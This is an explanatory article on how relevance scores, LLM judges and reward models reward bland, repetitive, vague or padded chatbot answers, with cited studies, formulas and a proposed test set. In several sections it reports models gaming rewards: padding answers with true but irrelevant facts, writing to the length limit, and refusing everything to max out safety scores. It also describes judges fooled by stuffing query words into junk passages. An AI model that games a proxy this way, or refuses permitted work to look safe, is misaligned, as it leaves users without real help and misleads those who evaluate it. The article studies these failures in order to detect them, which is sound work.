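Shomee and colleagues recommend reading relevance together with a separate specificity score. Their score is based on whether the retrieved sources support the hazard, location, timeline and intensity in each claim, with these details weighted at 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If an answer never mentions a detail, that detail drops out of the average. An answer that gives only the correct hazard therefore gets 0.6/0.6, a perfect 1. An answer that also gives the right location but adds a date range that the sources don't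 support gets 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. To reward specific answers, a developer would have to count missing details as zeros, at least where the question calls for them.

### Learning from "I don't know"

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz went beyond adjusting the cosine and trained a small scorer. It uses BERT's next-sentence features, a list of 768 numbers. BERT itself stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. If **x** stands for those numbers, the score is a logistic regression:

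$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Training sets only the weights **w** and the constant *b*. For each of 3,750 conversations, the training data contains the real reply, labeled 1, and the sentence "i don't know", labeled 0, which is the only bad reply used. A penalty on the size of the weights (L1 regularization) pushes most of them towards zero. BERT's own next-sentence predictions were about as accurate when all but seven of the 768 numbers were set to zero.

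The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of relevance on the four collections from the 2022 comparison. The researchers trained every scorer except BERT's own predictor on HUMOD's film dialogue.

| Scorer | HUMOD | USR-TC | P-DD | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned next-utterance prediction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" scorer | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| The same, without the penalty on weights | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
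| The same, with random wrong replies | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| BERT's own next-sentence predictor | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The scorer did much better on HUMOD and somewhat worse on P-DD, the collection of everyday talk. Random wrong replies worked about as well as "i don't know", as did "i couldn't say" and "i'm ok", so that particular phrase doesn't explain the gain. Much of the scorer's improvement over BERT's own predictor comes from spreading the scores more evenly. By rank correlation, which ignores spacing, the two are nearly equal on HUMOD (0.58 and 0.59) and equal on P-DD (0.53).

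The scorer can rate a good reply highly even when it shares no words with the question. It gave 4.60 on a five-point scale to "Sometimes", the film character's answer about wishes, which is close to the human rating. But it also gave 3.81 to a random line, "What's your real name?", which people had given the lowest mark.

Training pushes the score of "i don't know" towards zero in every conversation, which deals with reply D but also penalizes the phrase where it is relevant. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz point out that "i don't know" is a far more relevant reply to a question about the key to artificial general intelligence than to somebody's complaint about a terrible week. They tried a training objective that only required the real reply to score sufficiently higher than "i don't know", and it did no better. The scorer was not trained on replies like B. Reply B resembles a real reply much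 more than it resembles "i don't know", so it would probably score well.

### Telling the embedding model what to look for

Some recent embedding models accept, along with the query, an instruction describing the kind of text the user wants. The instruction changes the query's vector but not those of the candidate texts. In principle, a developer could use it to ask for replies that solve the problem in the query instead of texts that resemble the query.

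*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to study chatbots that keep explaining themselves when told to give only an answer. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored how relevant the text before the answer was to the question, with an instruction that asked for reasoning that would help answer it. Over 600 outputs, the score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.829 with five annotators' relevance ratings. A small embedding model without an instruction, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reached 0.809.

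Both figures are much higher than the correlations in the previous table, but 198 of the 600 outputs had no text before the answer and so, by definition, got the lowest human rating and a similarity of 0. A score that put the other 402 in random order would still have a correlation of at least about 0.69. The difference between the two models is small, and part of it may come from Qwen's greater size rather than the instruction.

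Lei and colleagues warn that a paraphrase of the question can still get a high score. They therefore had GPT-5.5 sort each text into one of five categories, including "paraphrase-only" and relevant statements without reasoning. GPT-5.5's labels matched the annotators' 98.8% of the time on whether a text contained reasoning, again counting the empty outputs. An instruction may move reply A closer to the question, but this study gives no reason to expect it to move a paraphrase farther away.

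### Reading the question and the reply together

A reranker is a model that takes a query and a candidate text as one input and produces a single relevance score. Search systems use rerankers to reorder a short list of results. A reranker can, in principle, connect "reset" in the question with "hold the recessed button" in the reply, which is difficult for a model that turns each text into a vector separately. BERT's next-sentence predictor also takes both texts as one input, and on HUMOD it did far better than cosine similarity between embeddings from the same model.

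Shomee and colleagues used a reranker, bge-reranker-base, to find out which points in an answer matter. If *R* is the reranker's score for the question *q* and the answer *a*, the value of point *i* is the drop in the score when the program deletes it:

$$\Delta_i = R(q,a) - R(q,a_{-i})$$

A negative value means the answer scores higher without the point. The program then puts the points with the highest values first. This changed the order in 1,393 of GPT-4o's 1,412 answers, and the researchers conclude that the reranker reweights the points meaningfully. The reordering alone is weak evidence for that, because randomly shuffling an answer with five points would change the order more than 99% of the time.

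The reranker also gave Gemini's answers a higher average score than GPT-4o's (7.08 against 6.69), although Gemini's were less specific. Rerankers learn from examples of relevant passages, so the score they give a vague answer depends on how vague passages were labeled in those examples.

### Asking a large language model

An LLM judge can apply a written definition of relevance, which cosine similarity cannot do. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) called similarity a short-sighted interpretation of relevance and expected language models to do better. They compared the two on 9,260 pairs of web search queries and passages, which people had rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The best language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the passages only about as well as Google's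 Gemini embedding model.

The researchers blame the human ratings. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it gave the top mark to 94 passages that people had marked as irrelevant. Benescu and de Jong reread them and concluded that people had been wrong about 89. One query asked for the difference between two McDonald's burgers, and people gave a 0 to a passage that began "One slice of cheese instead of two." Like reply A, the passage answers the question without repeating much of it, and its cosine with the query was only 0.43.

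Some of the 89 cases are less clear. For the query "example of monotonic function", the researchers side with GPT-5.1 in giving top marks to a passage about a percentage that had grown "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. A student looking for math help might prefer the human rating. Benescu and de Jong suggest having trained annotators check such disagreements.

If they are broadly right, human labels can share the bias of similarity scores, and a test against those labels will make the embeddings look better than they are. Reference labels can also be wrong in cruder ways. In one case from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the correct answer to a yes-or-no question was a plain "no". That answer was labeled 2, while a jumble of unrelated questions was labeled 4.

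### What should the judge reward?

The score for reply B depends on the rubric, the written instructions for scoring. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests spoken chatbots in English and Japanese, with GPT-5 nano as judge. Its rubric for relevance gives 0 to an irrelevant or meaningless reply, 1 to a partially relevant, vague, generic or incomplete one, and 2 to a relevant and responsive one. Under these rules A should get 2, B 1 and C 0, which is the order most people would choose.

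This score doesn't measure factual correctness, so a developer needs to measure that separately. PersonaPlex-RL, one of the better chatbots, averaged 77.7 out of 100 for relevance but 26.2 for correctness. Fukuda and colleagues also note that a reply admitting that the chatbot can't answer may be relevant and still get a low correctness score. Reply D could therefore get anything from 0 to 2 for relevance, depending on how the judge reads it.

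Other rubrics from 2026 would treat B differently. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) scores completeness separately from relevance. Its relevance scale gives a 5 only to an answer that addresses the question directly and precisely, and a 3 to one that misses the core of the question. B would probably get a 3 or less for relevance.

The judge in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) first decides whether the text genuinely attempts to answer. A refusal gets 0 on everything, much as in the Ragas rule for noncommittal answers. Other answers get 1 to 5 for relevance. In the paper, relevance means staying on topic, but the judge's prompt doesn't define it. If B passes as an attempt, it could get full marks for relevance. A developer who replaces BERTScore with a judge but asks only for "relevance" may pay more for a score with the same fault.

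Asking a narrower question avoids some of these problems. The hamel.dev page *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends studying an application's actual errors and then writing pass-or-fail checks for them, using an LLM judge or ordinary code. For the router help desk, the check could be whether the reply gives the user a step to try, which A does and B doesn't. The page still recommends cosine similarity for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is.

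### How judges go wrong

Language models can also wrongly judge a passage relevant because it repeats words from the query. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, noticed that passages models wrongly accepted often contained the query's words. With GPT-4o as judge, wrongly accepted passages contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for correctly rejected ones.

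To test whether the query words caused the errors, the researchers made passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random place. These passages should be rated 0, but with a short prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant. Longer prompts, which asked for an explanation or for separate ratings of match and trustworthiness, reduced these errors, and GPT-4o rarely made them. The models generally made more errors when the researchers inserted query words into real passages about something else, though most of those errors were a rating of 1 instead of 0.

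Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this weakness. The short prompt agreed well with human labels but was much easier to fool than the longer ones.

All nine models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably harder to fool. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that a passage's length can also bias its relevance label. The study rewrote passages to be longer or shorter while keeping their meaning. Shortening consistently lowered the labels. Lengthening raised labels that had started out low, but could lower those of highly relevant passages. This bias might raise the score of a padded version of reply B and lower that of a terse, correct answer.

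Both experiments used search passages, so they don't show directly how a judge would rank a vague reply against a helpful one. They do suggest that a test of this should control for repeated words and length.

### What does each option cost?

Benescu and de Jong quote $0.15 per million tokens for Gemini embeddings and, for GPT-5.1, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a developer wants to score 10,000 replies, and each question and reply together total 100 tokens. A judge also needs a rubric, which we assume is 500 tokens long.

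| Method | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 million | $0.15 |
| Judge, 10-token verdict | 6 million in, 0.1 million out | $8.50 |
| Judge, 500 tokens of reasoning first | 6 million in, 5.1 million out | $58.50 |

The judge costs about 57 times as much as the embeddings, or 390 times as much with reasoning. For an occasional evaluation, even the higher cost of $58.50 is less than a person would charge to read a few hundred replies. The difference matters more in training, where scoring ten million replies would cost $150 with embeddings and $8,500 with the judge's short verdicts.

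At mid-2024 prices, Alaofi and colleagues paid $29.49 to label 4,222 passages with GPT-4 and $2.63 to label them with the open-weight LLaMA3 70B. The two models agreed with people to a similar degree when the only labels were relevant and not relevant. Whatever the prices, embeddings keep one advantage in search, because a program can store a document's vector and reuse it for every query, while a judge has to read the document again each time.

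A developer can also combine the two by discarding replies with very low cosines and sending the rest to a judge. Benescu and de Jong point out that, in search, the judge then never receives relevant texts that were discarded for their low cosines. A developer who filters chatbot replies this way should therefore also send the judge a sample of the discarded ones.

### A test for any relevance score

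Whatever method a developer chooses, a small test set can show whether it has the fault. Each question needs five replies: the four types from the router example and an exact copy of the question. A person has to write only the helpful and generic replies. The off-topic reply can be the helpful reply to a different question, which also keeps the style similar. The content-free reply can be a stock phrase, and a program can copy the question.

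| Comparison | Correct result | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and off-topic | Helpful scores higher | The score can't recognize the subject |
| Generic and off-topic | Generic scores higher | The score rewards detail about anything |
| Helpful and content-free | Helpful scores higher | The score favors replies that fit everywhere |
| Helpful and echo | Helpful scores higher | The score rewards copying |
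| Helpful and generic | Helpful scores at least as high | The score rewards repeated words over answers |

The last row allows a tie because both replies are on-topic and may deserve the same score under the narrow definition of relevance. If the developer wants the score to measure helpfulness, a tie should count as an error. The table leaves out comparisons that reasonable people could disagree about, such as whether an evasion is more relevant than an echo.

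The helpful and generic replies should be about equally long, since length affects both cosines and judges. Half of the helpful replies should repeat words from the question and half should avoid them. A score that passes only when the helpful reply repeats those words still measures overlap. Questions that nobody could answer, such as what a router will cost in ten years, belong in a separate group, because "I don't know" is a good reply to them.

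A hundred questions would be enough to find a serious fault. If the helpful reply wins 90 of 100 comparisons with the generic one, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The developer should report each type of comparison separately. With the *F*₁ scores from the worked example, BERTScore gets three of the five comparisons right for the router question. An overall result of 60% would hide that it ranked both the evasion and the echo above the answer.

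## Do other proxy measures reward bland answers too?

Several proxy measures that involve no embeddings also reward bland answers. This tends to happen when a measure penalizes errors in what a reply says but gives no credit for what the reply adds. Suppose a scorer accepts a claim with probability *p*, gives *g* points for an accepted claim and takes away *c* points for a rejected one. Adding the claim changes the expected score by

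$$pg - (1-p)c$$

If *g* is 0, any claim that might be rejected lowers the expected score, so the safest reply makes no claims. Adding another claim always helps if *c* is 0, however long the reply already is. When both are positive, a claim is worth adding if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). For example, if a mistake lowers the score three times as much as a correct claim raises it, the chatbot should be more than 75% sure of a claim before adding it.

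Blandness can also come from averaging over many acceptable answers. Good answers to one question may have little in common, and a reply containing only what they share can then outscore each of them. For example, the best fixed reply under cosine similarity is one whose embedding points along the mean of the query embeddings.

### Why early chatbots said "I don't know"

Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s learned from large collections of conversations and often gave the same few replies to everything. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) blamed the practice of maximizing the likelihood of the reply given the message.

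Jiwei Li's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives examples from a chatbot trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64.

The thesis explains that dull replies are similar to each other, while interesting ones differ. Suppose 10% of people who are asked their age say "I don't know" and the other 90% are spread evenly over 60 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.5%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply even though most people gave their age. A program that chose replies at random, in proportion to these probabilities, would give an age 90% of the time. The probabilities are accurate, so the problem in this example comes from searching for the single most likely reply.

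### The mutual-information remedy

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply *y* that has the highest mutual information with the message *x*. This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term penalizes a reply for being common whatever the message. A weight λ controls the size of the penalty, so the chatbot picks

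$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\,\big\{\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda\log p(y)\big\}$$

Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of all replies and "Twenty-five" makes up 0.05%. With λ at 1, "I don't know" scores 0 because it is no more common after this question than in general. "Twenty-five" is 30 times as common after this question as in general, so it scores about 3.4. It scores higher than "I don't know" at any λ above about 0.36.

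The penalty also favors ungrammatical sentences, because they are rare too. The thesis describes limiting it to the first few words of the reply, since mistakes tended to appear later in the sentence. Bayes' theorem gives another version of the formula:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\,\big\{(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\log p(x\mid y)\big\}$$

The new term is the probability of the message given the reply. It is low for "I don't know" because that reply could follow almost any message. A program can't compute this term until the reply is complete, so it first generates a long list of likely replies and then reorders them.

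On Twitter conversations, reordering raised the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22. The ratio of distinct two-word sequences to total words rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Crowdworkers also preferred the reordered replies by a small margin, although they had been told to favor specific replies over generic ones.

But a message is also easy to guess from a reply that repeats it. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) gives an example in which someone asks what another person did with a man in a bar last night. A standard chatbot replied "Nothing at all." The mutual-information version replied "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night", which is longer but no more informative.

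They measured how many words each reply shared with the last message. With the second version of the formula, this overlap rose from 15.6 to 31.5 on DailyDialog and from 22.5 to 37.8 on film subtitles. Human ratings of how specific and varied the replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed (3.05 before and 3.02 after). The formula was meant to remedy content-free replies like D, but it encouraged replies more like B, which repeats the user's words. Ragas works on a similar principle and has the same risk.

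Zhou and colleagues trained their own chatbot with a different reward. They damaged the conversation, for example by shuffling or deleting words, and measured how much less likely the reply became:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid x_{\text{damaged}})$$

Penalizing the chatbot for giving the same reply to a damaged conversation resembles the first mutual-information formula, except that the comparison is with a damaged conversation instead of none. "I don't know" is about equally likely after the real conversation and the damaged one, so it scores close to zero. The full method, which added this penalty, raised the human rating to 3.34 without increasing the overlap.

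### Can a chatbot be accurate by saying less?

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. To calculate it for a long answer, a program can split the answer into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each one. An answer with a single supported claim has a precision of 1, which is higher than the 0.96 for an answer with 48 supported claims out of 50.

If an answer has *T* claims and a precision of *P*, adding a claim with probability *p* of being correct changes the expected precision by (*p* − *P*)/(*T* + 1). This has the same form as the earlier formula for adding a word to a reply under BERTScore. A chatbot that maximizes precision should therefore leave out any claim it is less sure of than its average claim.

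Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so choosing the most precise answers may not explain the whole drop.

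They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}\left[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

*F* is the number of correct claims and *T* is the number of all claims. The first term is precision, slightly adjusted, and the second rewards detail. In the third term, a language model compares the answer *y* with the original model's answer to the same question, and 𝕀 is 1 if it judges *y* better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

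The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
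| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of precision to avoid dividing by zero, which also gives some credit for saying more. One correct claim out of one scores only 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91.

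Adding the detail term improved precision and detail but made the answers worse. The model had learned to add correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Most of that answer, like the reply about the ferry, is specific and possibly true but doesn't help the person who asked.

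Comparing the answer with another answer fixed this better than the detail term did, and the paper's main model sets the weight on detail to 0. A small weight of 0.01 produced more correct claims but slightly lowered the win rate. At a weight of 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again. Doubling the number of correct claims at that weight adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.1 for beating the original answer. Language models made all these judgments, since checking long answers by hand would have cost too much.

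### Safety scores and refusals

A chatbot can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. Developers have commonly trained models to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, so the models have to guess what the user intends.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the neutral request in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

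For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method called safe-completions, which scores the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

Safety, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a borderline case. Helpfulness, *h*, also ranges from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

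A bare refusal might have a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with useful alternatives might get 0.6. Dangerous instructions get 0 no matter how helpful they are.

To isolate the effect of this change, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 with o3, though those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

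| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The new method made answers much more helpful without making them less safe overall, although the test model scored slightly lower for safety in automated grading on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

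A generic reply is the right one for some of these questions. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common methods of car theft but not instructions that would help somebody steal a car, so rewarding specific detail would be dangerous here. The helpfulness score avoids this danger because it raises the reward only if the answer is also safe.

### Do people prefer typical answers?

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If people prefer familiar text, this process could make answers more alike even if the reward model predicts those preferences perfectly.

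Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same rating for correctness. They then checked whether the answer that a base model found more likely also had a higher rating for helpfulness. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities indicate how typical an answer is. Their formula for the rating is

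$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is the base model's probability and ε is noise. If people had no preference for typical text, α would be 0. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a margin of 0.07.

Putting this rating into the earlier formula for training with a penalty β gives

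$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If γ is 5, training changes these to about 79%, 19%, 2% and 0.1%. The jokes are equally good, so this shift comes from people's slight preference for the familiar one.

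The estimate of α may be too high, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, complete answer might be both more likely under the base model and more helpful. Typical text can also be specific. For example, the most typical answer to a question about the capital of France is "Paris".

Zhang and colleagues also found that asking models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, can recover much of the variety. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

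Training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

### Do models prefer typical answers too?

*OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias" in LLM judges. When an instruction involves an idiom or a well-known fact, judges can favor familiar text over a response that follows the instruction exactly.

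Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

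The trained models did write more predictably. OLMo-2's stories were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token than before training, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25% less, when scored by a base model from the other family. Almost all of this drop came during training on example answers, before preference training, which is evidence against preferences as the main cause in these two families. However, when scored by each family's own trained model, the stories became still more predictable after the preference stage.

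When the models had to choose the better of two stories, training never increased their preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The experiment used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the models more sensitive to the length of a story and to which story came first.

The word "creative" in the instructions led one version of Zephyr to choose a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time. All the versions passed this check when asked which text was better, rather than which was more creative.

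### Have answers from different models grown alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Each of 25 models wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper describes just two clusters of these metaphors, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The 50 most similar responses to a question came from about eight different models on average.

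Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the description of two clusters in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They recorded what each response compared time to and applied several clustering methods, and none of the results supported that description. They also object that the original study compared the responses with answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to one prompt share a subject, so they will nearly always look similar by that standard. They leave open whether the effect is real.

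Qiu and colleagues used a stricter comparison in their study of 18 models, with 25 separate measures of similarity. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between responses by the same model, by different models and in random pairs, and combined them into

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

*N* is 1 if responses from different models are as similar as repeated responses from one model, and 0 if they are as different as random pairs.

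| Measure | *N* |
|---|---|
| Cosine between whole responses | 0.905 |
| Matching sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Standard closing phrases | 0.101 |

The models often said similar things in different words. The trends over time also depend on the measure: between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models from five families fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-response embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence matching. Among the measures that changed significantly, each model's own responses became more alike on 17 of 22, while responses by different models moved apart on 14 of 21.

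Sentence matching probably measures similarity in content better than the cosine between whole responses does. On 90 pairs of responses, sentence matching correlated with human ratings of similarity in meaning at 0.61 and the cosine at 0.42, though both used the same embedding model. The cosine can exaggerate how alike two responses are for much the same reason that it overrates reply B.

Answers can be similar without being bland. If all 18 models told the user to hold the recessed button for ten seconds, their answers would be nearly identical but still helpful.

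### Proxies that reward length, confidence and jargon

Some proxies reward writing too much instead. In the training experiments described earlier, a reward based on recall led a model to write far too many critiques, and a reward model trained on human preferences led another to write until it reached the length limit.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for several biases, including preferences for longer responses and for confident answers over hedged ones. A judge that prefers confident answers would mark down reply D, "I'm not sure, it depends", even for a question that nobody could answer. People may have a similar bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that raters are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds confident or uses complex language.

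In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that the same models made errors in both directions. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the two versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models' choices on those pairs mostly matched theirs. The models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs. They overrated both, even though jargon makes an answer sound more specific and vagueness makes it sound less so.

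A vague answer can also be long. In one example, the original answer explains that exercise reduces a particular kind of fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being, without explaining how. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

### What decides the direction?

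The formula for adding a claim can account for both kinds of error. Suppose a scorer accepts a vague claim 98% of the time and a specific one 85% of the time, because a specific claim is easier to get wrong. The table shows the expected change in score from adding each kind of claim, using invented point values.

| Scoring rule | Vague claim | Specific claim | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
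| No credit, 3 points off for an error | −0.06 | −0.45 | Saying nothing |
| 1 point for any accepted claim, 3 off for an error | 0.92 | 0.40 | Many vague claims |
| 1 point if vague, 2 if specific, 3 off for an error | 0.92 | 1.25 | Specific claims |
| 1 point if vague, 2 if specific, nothing off | 0.98 | 1.70 | Specific claims, true or not |

Safety scores used alone follow the first rule, so a refusal satisfies them. The second rule produces long, vague answers like the one about exercise, because it rewards the number of claims regardless of how much information each one contains. Under the last rule, even an invented detail that the scorer accepts 60% of the time gets 1.2 points on average, more than a vague but true claim.

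None of these rules checks whether a claim bears on the question. The detail term in the factual-reasoning reward didn't check this either, and the model trained on only that term and precision drifted into true but irrelevant facts. Query-reply similarity favors claims about the right subject, but it gives the most credit to words already in the query.

Most scorers have unstated rules, but a developer can estimate them by adding sentences to real answers, one at a time, and checking how each changes the score. The sentences should be about the same length and include a vague statement, a correct detail, a wrong detail and an irrelevant fact.

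Developers can change what a reward model favors by changing its training examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague or had one of the other exaggerated features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which the models had already judged much as people did.
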